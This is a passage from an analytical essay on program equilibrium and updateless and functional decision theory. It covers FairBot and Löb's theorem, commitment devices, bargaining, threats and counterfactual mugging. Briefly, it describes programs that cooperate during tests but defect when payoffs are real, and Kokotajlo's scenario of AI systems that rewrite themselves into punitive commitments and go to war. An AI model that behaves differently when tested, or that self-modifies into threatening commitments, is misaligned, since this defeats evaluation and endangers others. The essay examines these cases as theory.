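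Now suppose that A and B each submit a FairBot. Let *X* be the statement that A's program gives and *Y* the statement that B's program gives. Peano Arithmetic can prove each of the following:

1. □*Y* → *X*, and □*X* → *Y*. This follows from the code, because each program gives if there is a proof that the other gives.
2. (□*X* and □*Y*) → (*X* and *Y*). This combines the two halves of step 1.
3. □(*X* and *Y*) → (□*X* and □*Y*). A proof that both give yields a proof that each gives.
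4. □(*X* and *Y*) → (*X* and *Y*). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. *X* and *Y*. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since Peano Arithmetic proves that both programs give, each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both give.

The argument requires only that each program gives if it can prove that the other does, not that the two programs are alike. FairBots written in different languages therefore cooperate, and so do some FairBots that use different proof systems. A real program can search only for proofs up to a certain length, but a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs gives the same result if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* using Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

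Campbell raised a circularity problem for constrained maximisers, since each cooperates only if the other does. CliqueBot avoids the circle by responding to the other program's text rather than its choice. FairBot does respond to the other's choice, but by Löb's theorem two FairBots still reach a definite choice, which is to cooperate. Gauthier's idea of conditional cooperation is therefore coherent, at least for agents whose conditions are as precise as these programs'.

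The outcome depends on the exact condition, however. If two programs each give unless they can prove that the other takes, both take, even though their rule seems more generous than FairBot's because it gives by default. Their code is FairBot's with "give" and "take" exchanged, and the same exchange turns the proof above into a proof that both take.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what this program and FairBot do against each other when both are limited to proofs of the same length. The two programs are mirror images, and swapping the two acts throughout a proof doesn't change its length, so they must make opposite choices. FairBot never gives to a program that takes, so FairBot takes and the more generous program gives.

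### Should a program exploit the trusting?

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect without losing anything. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with either.

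The second proof needs a stronger system than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano Arithmetic does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. Showing this requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove everything. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot looks for the second proof in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used Peano Arithmetic alone for both proofs, two PrudentBots could not cooperate.

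In B's place, PrudentBot would take from an A that always gives, as FDT recommends when a partner trusts everyone. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, at some risk of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. One can describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

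The example shows that one doesn't owe cooperation to everything that fits the role of a cooperator, but it doesn't justify cheating a trusting person. Barasz and colleagues add that someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would have different payoffs and would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Any duty to a trusting partner therefore has to be included in the payoffs already, as it had to be under FDT.

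No program, including PrudentBot, is best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write another that cooperates with everyone except that program. The best choice of program therefore depends on which others it is likely to meet.

### An unequal bargain

The prisoner's dilemma between programs is usually symmetrical, but proof-based programs can also keep the deal from the back room. Every step of the proof above still works if we replace "gives" with "keeps the deal", which means always giving for A and giving with probability 8/9 for B. The two programs must define the deal in the same way, because the argument does not apply if each searches for a proof that the other accepts different terms.

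Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) gave a more general account of such bargains in *A commitment folk theorem*. They replaced programs with abstract commitment devices, each of which selects an act in response to the other player's device. The devices can be lawyers, contracts or newspaper advertisements. A device responds to the other device rather than to the act it selects, because responding to acts could produce contradictions. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

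Their theorem is that for any two-player game, some set of devices lets the players reach every feasible payoff pair that gives each at least its minimax payoff. Each player may choose an act without committing, and the other's device cannot respond to which act that is.

For the button game, one can describe the deal as a lottery over pairs of acts. With probability 8/9, both give. With probability 1/9, A gives and B takes. This yields the agreed payoffs:

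- A expects (8/9) × 3 + (1/9) × 0 = 8/3
- B expects (8/9) × 2 + (1/9) × 3 = 19/9

Each player submits a description of this lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and "take" as a fallback act. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 8/9, both give. If it is higher, A gives and B takes. If the descriptions don't match, both take.

Suppose A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.5. The sum is 1.2, and its fractional part is 0.2, so both give. If B picks its number at random, the fractional part is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number A picks, so A can't rig the lottery. Likewise, B can't rig it if A picks at random. A player who submits a different description gets at most 1 instead of 8/3 or 19/9, so both submit the agreed one.

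The lottery isn't necessary here, since Tennenholtz's programs reach the same payoffs by having B's program randomise on its own. A joint lottery matters in games where the players have to take turns. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players can each fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if neither does. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If they randomise independently, each fighting with the same probability, each can expect at most 3⅛, compared with 5 if a joint lottery decides who relinquishes.

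The lottery also requires A to honour a bet it has lost, like the agent who called the coin wrongly in Vaniver's example. One time in nine, A's device gives while B's takes, and A gets 0, although it would have got 1 by taking. If A could withdraw after seeing the result, it would. B would foresee this and would no longer accept the same terms.

The same set of devices supports mutual giving, mutual taking, and the deal worth 3.5 to A and 1 to B, so the theorem doesn't determine which deal the players reach. If they submit devices for different deals, both take. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking first, but even a non-binding conversation makes it fairly likely. The talk in the back room was useless to A and B when they had to press the buttons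 themselves, but now they can use it to agree on which device to submit.

### When one party has something to hide

Kalai and colleagues assume that both players know the payoffs. But bargainers often have private information about themselves, and revealing it can be dangerous. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the theorem to such cases by using devices that determine both how to act and whether to reveal their owners' private information.

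In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first proposes how to divide it. The second may be militarily weak or strong, and only it knows which. It also has a vulnerable point in one of two places. If the first country is confident enough that the second is weak, it makes an offer that a strong country would reject, so they go to war if the second is strong. A strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the vulnerable point, which would let the first country make a sneak attack. So it refuses inspections, and the countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

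The second country would gladly reveal the facts in exchange for a fair division, but this creates a compliance problem because the first country gains by misusing the facts once it has them. Conditional disclosure solves the problem because the second country's device admits the inspectors only if the first country's device will keep to the agreed division and not attack. If the first country submits any other device, it learns nothing, and the second country's device punishes it.

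Forges had already proved a theorem for players with private information in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). Her players could not verifiably reveal their information, so a deal also had to give each a reason to report it truthfully. In some settings, no efficient deal meets this condition. Di Giovanni and Clifton drop the condition and show that devices can support any feasible deal that each player, given its private information, prefers to being punished by others who conceal theirs.

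They can drop it because they assume that a player may withhold information but can't falsify it. That might hold for a country's army if inspectors can check it. The assumption is less plausible for what a bargainer privately wants, unless the other side can read that in its code too.

### Why a CDT agent would submit the same program

None of these equilibria requires the agents to use FDT or UDT. Suppose A is a CDT agent that expects B to submit the CliqueBot for their deal. A gets 8/3 if it submits a copy and at most 1 if it submits anything else. A's choice causes this difference, because B's program reads A's program. Defecting is therefore no longer dominant, and CDT recommends submitting the copy.

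A CDT agent can therefore submit a program for the same reason it would sign a binding contract. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which studies language models in games of this kind, also attributes the cooperation to credible commitments that rest on inspecting the other player's code. The one-shot dilemma was meant to exclude such commitments, but A and B can make them here because they can't interrupt their programs.

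If A and B can interrupt their programs, the compliance problem returns. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not have the authority to carry out the acts they select. Suppose B's program returns "give" and B has to press the button. B has the same choice as before, and the program's output is only a recommendation. Kalai and colleagues ask whether players can make their own commitment devices or need someone outside the game to supply them. If they need someone outside, then an outside force holds A and B to the bargain.

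Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and they answer "no, not yet". Their results assume that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might require enormous computations. Even if engineers overcame both obstacles, the results would show only that players who can bind themselves in this way should do so, and would not give an agent that hasn't bound itself a reason to comply.

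### When nobody can see a change of mind

Duclaux and colleagues prove an exact version of this limitation for programs that receive only partial information about each other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit, any information that program might receive and any act, it could submit another program that looks the same to the other side but selects that act. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure-strategy equilibria. In the button game, this means that both players take.

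B's program can reward A only for something it can detect. If A replaces a program that gives with an identical-looking one that takes, B's choice stays the same and A gains 1. An ordinary promise between strangers is similar, because it sounds the same whether or not the speaker means to keep it.

Testing the other program may not help. If B's program can tell a test from the real game, it can give during every test and take when the payoffs are real. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter cheating only if programs can't tell them from the real game.

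Programs can also cooperate without full access to each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a number that indicates how different the two programs are, and it cooperates if that number is at or below its own threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise. In the paper's example, the noise is drawn separately for each program from between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

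Suppose A and B submit programs of this kind in the button game, and B lowers its threshold to 0.9. The programs now differ by 0.1, so B's program gives only 80% of the time and A's only 90%. B gains 0.2 by taking more often and loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 because A gives less often, so it breaks even. If A lowered its threshold to 0.9 instead, it would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3. Mutual giving is therefore an equilibrium, though only just. It depends on a signal that changes as soon as a player makes its program less cooperative.

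Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much each program learned about its opponent in experiments with eight programs. The programs played a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. With full access to the code, both cooperation and defection were possible equilibria. Every fully cooperative equilibrium included a bounded version of FairBot, which each player chose at least one time in nine.

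They then let programs spread in proportion to how well they did. From random starting populations, every simulation with full access ended in complete cooperation. FairBot often shared the final population with programs that always cooperate, since all of them earned the same. With less information, equilibria could support less cooperation and less cooperation spread, except in some narrow ranges where programs had little information about each other. The numbers depend on the chosen programs, but the pattern fits the theorem, because programs that can detect less are less able to make their cooperation conditional.

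### Can an agent's own reasoning be the program?

A defender of FDT can reply that B doesn't need to submit a program, because B's own reasoning already is one. Suppose A has read B's whole decision procedure, including what B does when it has second thoughts. If that procedure is to accept the deal and then take, A sees this and takes. When B deliberates at the button, it is running the code that A read, so it should choose the output of that code that has the best results, which is to keep the deal. Barasz and colleagues compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem and say that proposed alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work.

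This reply is right that choosing a program differs from being one. A CDT agent does well if it can choose its program, but badly if A has read the agent's own code, because that code returns "take". An FDT agent does well in both cases and needs no earlier act of commitment. But a causal decision theorist can still call the CDT agent that does badly unlucky rather than irrational. The theorems about programs don't settle that dispute, because in them no player has a choice left after submitting its code.

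FairBot is not an FDT agent either. Its code doesn't mention payoffs, so it would give to another FairBot even in a game where giving hurt them both. It also never compares its options, which an FDT agent must do. It avoids the problem of impossible suppositions only because it follows a fixed rule, which someone else had to decide was worth following.

Program equilibrium and FDT also differ in what they hold fixed. To test for equilibrium, one changes B's program but not A's. A's CliqueBot then detects the change and takes. FDT instead supposes that A's output changes along with B's if the two reason alike. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), which extends superrational reasoning to asymmetrical games, draws the same contrast. In program equilibrium, nothing guarantees that the two programs would still have matched if the players had picked another strategy.

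The difference matters in practice when A and B have identical code but neither can see the other's. Without that access, the only program equilibrium is for both to take. Under FDT, both should still keep the deal. That recommendation rests entirely on the claim that their outputs would have changed together, and the theorems about programs that read each other's code don't support that claim.

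## Which agreement binds the agent, and from which earlier point of view?

Even if every difficulty about functions and predictions were solved, so that A and B had good reason to keep any deal they struck, they would still have to agree on one. A's favourite deal is worth 3.5 to A and 1 to B, while B's favourite is worth 1 to A and 8/3 to B. There is a range of efficient deals between these two, in which neither party can gain more unless the other loses. FDT and UDT don't select one of them. They specify how an agent should choose given its beliefs about the other party, and those beliefs can lead two careful reasoners to make incompatible demands.

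### Two fair demands and no deal

Suppose A concludes that Nash's solution is fair, and B concludes that Kalai and Smorodinsky's is. Each resolves to take unless it gets at least its fair share, so A insists on 3 and B on 19/9. No deal gives them both what they insist on, because B can get at most 2 if A gets 3, so they both take and get 1 each. Compared with accepting the other's solution, A loses 5/3 by holding out for an extra 1/3, and B loses 1 by holding out for an extra 1/9.

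In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) tells a similar story about two AI systems. Each thinks about game theory for a while and then rewrites itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts a demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts a demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

Greed can produce the same outcome. Suppose B would certainly accept the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, but A could hold out for its own favourite instead. If B gives in with probability *y* and otherwise takes, holding out is worth 1 + 2.5*y* to A, which is more than the deal's 8/3 when *y* is above 2/3. B's threshold is also 2/3, because the deal gives each party two-thirds of its largest possible gain. If each is 70% sure that the other will give in, A expects 2.75 from holding out and 2.67 from the deal, while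 B expects 2.17 from holding out and 2.11 from the deal. So both hold out and get 1, although each followed the policy that looked best from its own prior, as UDT recommends.

### Racing to commit

Either party would do better to commit before the other does. If B learns that A has irrevocably committed to a deal worth slightly less than 3.5 to A, B's best response is to accept it. Compared with the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, committing first therefore gains A almost 5/6 and would gain B almost 5/9.

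Kokotajlo's commitment races arise among agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their present options came about. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. He illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs out at once, they crash.

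An agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of the commitment while it can still change its own plans, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. An agent can learn of a commitment just by thinking about the other party, so thinking carefully can be a disadvantage. Adopting updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once, so agents in this position have a reason to adopt it early.

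Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the crash and choose a more sensible commitment. He says they must weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of moving first, and that this advantage will push them to commit much sooner than they otherwise should. All of them would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by not waiting. He isn't certain this is a big problem. But he recalls that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he couldn't really commit to anything.

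### Threats

Reasoning about policies applies to threats as well as promises. In an example from Schwarz, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. Once she has made the threat, he does better to pay than to refuse and expose her as a blackmailer, because exposing her would also make his indiscretion public. But if she knew that he would expose her, she wouldn't threaten him. An FDT agent in Donald's place refuses to pay for the same reason that it pays the driver in the desert.

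A blackmailer can reason in the same way. If the victim's decision depends on whether the blackmailer would carry out the threat, a policy of carrying it out may look best under the blackmailer's prior, even if doing so leaves the blackmailer worse off whenever the victim refuses. Gauthier's revised theory rules out most such threats, but FDT and UDT have no such restriction. They can make the blackmailer more committed to the threat and the victim more committed to refusing, and the result then depends on what each believes about the other.

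A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) shows how this works in Chicken. If other drivers predict that you will swerve for someone who always dares, they will commit to always daring. If you refuse to swerve even for them, you have made the same commitment, and you will crash. The commenter concludes that neither swerving nor daring can be right.

A natural compromise is to resist threats and accept fair offers, but the agent then needs a way to tell them apart. When A insists on 3 and says it will otherwise take, A regards this as an ordinary condition of doing business, but B regards it as a threat if B thinks A's fair share is 8/3. Neither can apply the rule until they agree on what is fair, which is the question they couldn't settle in the first place.

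### How far can they limit the damage?

If the parties can't agree on a division, they may still be able to make disagreement less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2022 doing this through a "safe Pareto improvement". Each party commits to change how it will play if the others do too, so that everyone is certain to do at least as well as they otherwise would have. Two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war.

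*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, explains when each party has its own reason to do this. The parties submit programs that can read each other, and the programs first work out how the bargaining would have gone. If it would have gone badly, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and the programs choose an efficient outcome that is in both sets.

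A party may hesitate to offer such a way out because the other could then bargain harder at less risk. Each program therefore adds only outcomes that leave the other party no better off, except that it may raise that party's payoff as far as a fixed floor. The floor is what that party would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. If both programs do this, neither party ends up below its floor. The result assumes that the parties commit simultaneously and know each other's payoffs. It also assumes, roughly, that neither expects the other to bargain harder because of the offer.

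In the post's example, two nations dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. Each nation's least favourite efficient outcome is for the other to take everything, which is worth 0 to it, so the method guarantees each nation at least 0 but can't guarantee more. A nation that is nearly sure the other will concede everything does best by insisting on everything, so it has no reason to make further concessions.

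The guarantee doesn't help A or B. A's least favourite efficient outcome is to give while B takes, which leaves A with 0, and B's is the reverse, but each can already secure 1 by taking. The guarantee would matter if either could press a third button that left both with −5, and both had committed to pressing it unless they got their way. It would then ensure that each got at least 0, but it wouldn't help them agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation.

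### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

UDT also needs a point of view from which to compare policies, and thought experiments usually supply one. In Soto's version of counterfactual mugging, a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, provided that you would have paid him had it landed heads. The stranger tells you that the coin has landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

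The policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. A UDT agent therefore pays, although it knows it will never receive the $1,000. With these amounts, paying is the better policy as long as the stranger is right about what you would have done more than 55% of the time.

Unlike the hitchhiker, who pays for a rescue she received, the person who pays here gets nothing. The case is closer to Vaniver's coin bet, except that the stranger tossed the coin without offering the bet first. Under UDT, the fact that you would have accepted the bet is enough reason to pay.

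A could use this against B without going to the back room. Suppose A tells B that it tossed a coin this morning. On tails, A would have pressed "give" and asked for nothing in return, but only if A predicted that B would give on heads. The coin landed heads, so A asks B to give. Before the toss, a policy of giving was worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ to B, so if B is updateless and believes A, it will press "give" and get nothing in return.

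### Whose prior, and from when?

The calculation assumes that you should judge your policies from just before the toss, when you knew the stranger's rules but not how the coin would land. Earlier, before you had heard of him, you might have thought you were just as likely to meet a stranger who rewards people for refusing to pay. Judged from that point, paying has no advantage. The description of the thought experiment sets the starting point, but in real life people already know a great deal by the time they make their first serious decision, and nothing determines which earlier moment they should judge from.

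A poor prior matters less to an agent that updates than to a UDT agent, because evidence will usually correct it. Two people who begin with different opinions about whether a coin is biased will more or less agree after a thousand tosses. A UDT agent still gives weight to histories that it now knows did not happen, in proportion to how likely it once thought they were, so its prior "never washes out" (*Pitfalls of building UDT agents*). According to the post, there is also probably no fully specified, objective prior over all possible universes. Two UDT agents could therefore share all their evidence and still disagree about which bargains to honour.

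Many philosophers would not look for an earlier point of view. Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* that most of them don't seem to believe in norms of rationality that connect one time with another. They think a rational person fits her beliefs to her present evidence, whatever she believed before. If the same is true of choices, what B thought in the back room does not bind B at the buttons.

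UDT's supporters also have doubts. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven open problems, including commitment races and UDT's inability to represent the special concern people seem to have for themselves. Its author has since said in an online exchange that he no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

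A critic asked the author why his future self would honour a commitment to UDT when it no longer wanted to. He answered that if his future self followed something like UDT, it would do so because it thought this was right, not because of the commitment. The critic cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to accept norms that bind people across time. The author was puzzled about why, in that case, the earlier self would want to overrule the later one, which knows more about which world is real. The critic replied that the two selves have different incentives, as the hitchhiker does before and after her rescue.

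### A bad surprise after the handshake

Suppose after A has given, B discovers that its "take" button is worth 2.5 instead of 1. Keeping the deal is now worth 2 + 2.5/9, or about 2.28, to B. Without a deal, both would have taken and B would have got 2.5. Under Gauthier's revised theory, B may break the deal because keeping it leaves B worse off than if it had never promised.

Under UDT, the answer depends on what A would have done if B's policy had been different. Suppose B knew beforehand that there was a 10% chance the button would turn out to yield 2.5. B could keep the deal in every case, or make an exception in that one.

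| B's policy | A's response | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the deal in every case | Gives | 2.13 |
| Make an exception | Gives anyway | 2.35 |
| Make an exception | Takes | 1.15 |

B should keep the deal even after the surprise if A can recognise people who will keep it in every case and deals only with them. If A would have tolerated an exception for the surprise, B should make that exception. A could tolerate it and still benefit, since a partner who keeps the deal nine times in ten is still worth 2.4 to A. UDT therefore handles a foreseen risk much as a well-drafted contract would, and an agent sometimes has to honour a deal that turned out to be lopsided.

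### When arithmetic has already settled the matter

Now suppose A and B can't agree on a division, so they let the trillionth digit of pi decide. If it is even, they will carry out A's favourite deal, and if it is odd, B's. Neither knows the digit, so A expects 2.25 and B expects about 1.83, which is better for both than no deal. B then computes the digit and finds it is even. Under A's deal, B must give every time while A gives only half the time. Keeping this deal is worth 1 to B, while taking would be worth 2.

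A coin toss could have gone the other way, but the digit could not have been odd, so B was always going to lose the bet. If B compares its policies using everything it now knows about arithmetic, it will see that honouring the bet never had any chance of a gain, and it will break the deal. To keep the deal, B must go on treating the digit as uncertain even after calculating it.

Soto argues that this forces a trade-off on any agent. Knowing more arithmetic is useful in many situations, but whenever an agent lets a fact influence its choices, it may lose a bargain that depended on its ignoring that fact. Soto argues that the agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned. If it didn't, the agent would be updateless and would gain nothing from the facts.

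Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. Such an agent learns by responding to news as its past self would have wanted, so the news can't hurt it. Soto agreed, but he thinks the trade-off remains, because the past self must choose which facts should influence which actions while it still knows very little. Agents with different priors will choose differently and may adopt incompatible policies. He also thinks it isn't enough to say that smarter agents will find a way to coordinate, because they will also be better at finding ways to get a little more than their share.

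Another commenter proposed that agents should ignore what they observe, as UDT requires, but use whatever they calculate. They would then never gain by avoiding thinking. An agent of this kind would pay the driver but would not honour the bet on pi, and the commenter accepts that loss. The loss would be small for A and B, who could toss a coin instead. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculating and observing. He also worries that an agent that follows this rule may meet others that don't and that committed themselves before thinking.

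### Possibilities that nobody had thought of

B could plan for a button that pays 2.5 only because it knew this might happen. Sometimes an agent encounters a possibility it had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) compares two ways to respond. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of the possibility. It then follows the policy that looks best from that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

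This differs from ordinary updating, because the open-minded agent doesn't condition on what has happened. Suppose A deals only with people who keep their deals in every case, and B had never considered that its button might give it 2.5. B now asks what probability it should have assigned to that payoff. Promising would still have been better than no deal unless the probability was above 5/6. So an open-minded B will usually keep the deal, while Gauthier's revised theory would release B from it whatever the probability.

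Macé and colleagues give the example of a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would dare whatever it did, while a crazy one always dares. If the predictor is crazy with probability *p*, always daring is worth −10*p* to Alice. Swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor will then dare too. She should therefore always dare only if *p* is below 1/10.

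Suppose crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice until she sees the predictor dare. If she is open-minded and decides she should have given the idea a probability of one half, she swerves. This saves her if the predictor really is crazy. But a normal predictor can foresee her reaction and dare just to put the idea into her head, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Alice could instead refuse to revise her policy whenever someone could exploit the revision. She would then keep daring, and a crazy predictor would crash into her. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior. They think following that policy matters more.

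An open-minded B has the same weakness. If a new idea can release B from its promise, A has to worry about who might be talking to B.

It is also unclear what probability an agent should give to something it has only just thought of. Under one popular rule, it should keep the ratios between its old probabilities the same, but this doesn't settle the probability of the new possibility, which Alice and B need. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that orthodox Bayesian theory can handle such discoveries without changes. Even if she is right, B must still decide how likely it should have thought the surprise was.

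*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* doubts in passing that the open-minded approach works. Soto thinks the approach helps identify which limited commitments look wise given what we know now, but does not remove the trade-off between learning and commitment. One commenter defends the approach by arguing that it can itself recommend that an agent stop revising its policy if the agent knows of a specific reason why revising would hurt. Without such a reason, the commenter argues, it would be arbitrary to assume that revising will do harm. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, also supports the approach.

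### Agreements that nobody made

The person who pays the stranger after the coin toss is honouring a bet that nobody offered. Gauthier similarly held that moral constraints are the ones rational people would have accepted in a bargain that never took place. The bargainers know who they are and what they own, but they may not use advantages they gained by making others worse off. Why anyone should keep such a hypothetical agreement needs a separate explanation from why B should keep a deal it actually made.

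An agreement doesn't bind you just because it would have been rational to make. Under Principle P it would, but then you should also tear out your hair because of an offer that Ed never made you. In 2013, Gauthier answered that following the terms of the imaginary bargain brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. This will appeal to people who want to live in one, but Gauthier also wanted to persuade people who care only about their own ends, and they may not want that.

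UDT handles the case of Ed better. If you never met him, nobody's conduct depended on whether you would tear out your hair, so a policy of doing so would hurt you without any benefit. The stranger's conduct did depend on whether you would pay. A UDT agent therefore has a reason to honour an imaginary agreement only if how other people treat the agent depends on whether it does so. This could be true in a society where people cooperate only with those who follow fair terms. But those terms would be the ones people actually expect, which may differ from what anyone would have agreed to in Gauthier's bargain.

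The deal also depends on how much the imaginary bargainers know. Suppose A and B bargain before learning who will have which buttons, and that their payoffs are comparable. Each has an even chance of either role, so both want the deal with the highest average payoff. Mutual giving averages 2.5 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal about 2.39, so they choose mutual giving. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" of this kind. Gauthier's bargainers know their positions, and in the button game they reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal.

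A UDT agent in A's place has the same choice of standpoint. If it judges its policies from before it knew its role, it will settle for 3. If it judges them from just after it learned its role, and thinks B will probably give in, it will hold out for 3.5. What A owes B depends on the standpoint, and UDT does not specify one.
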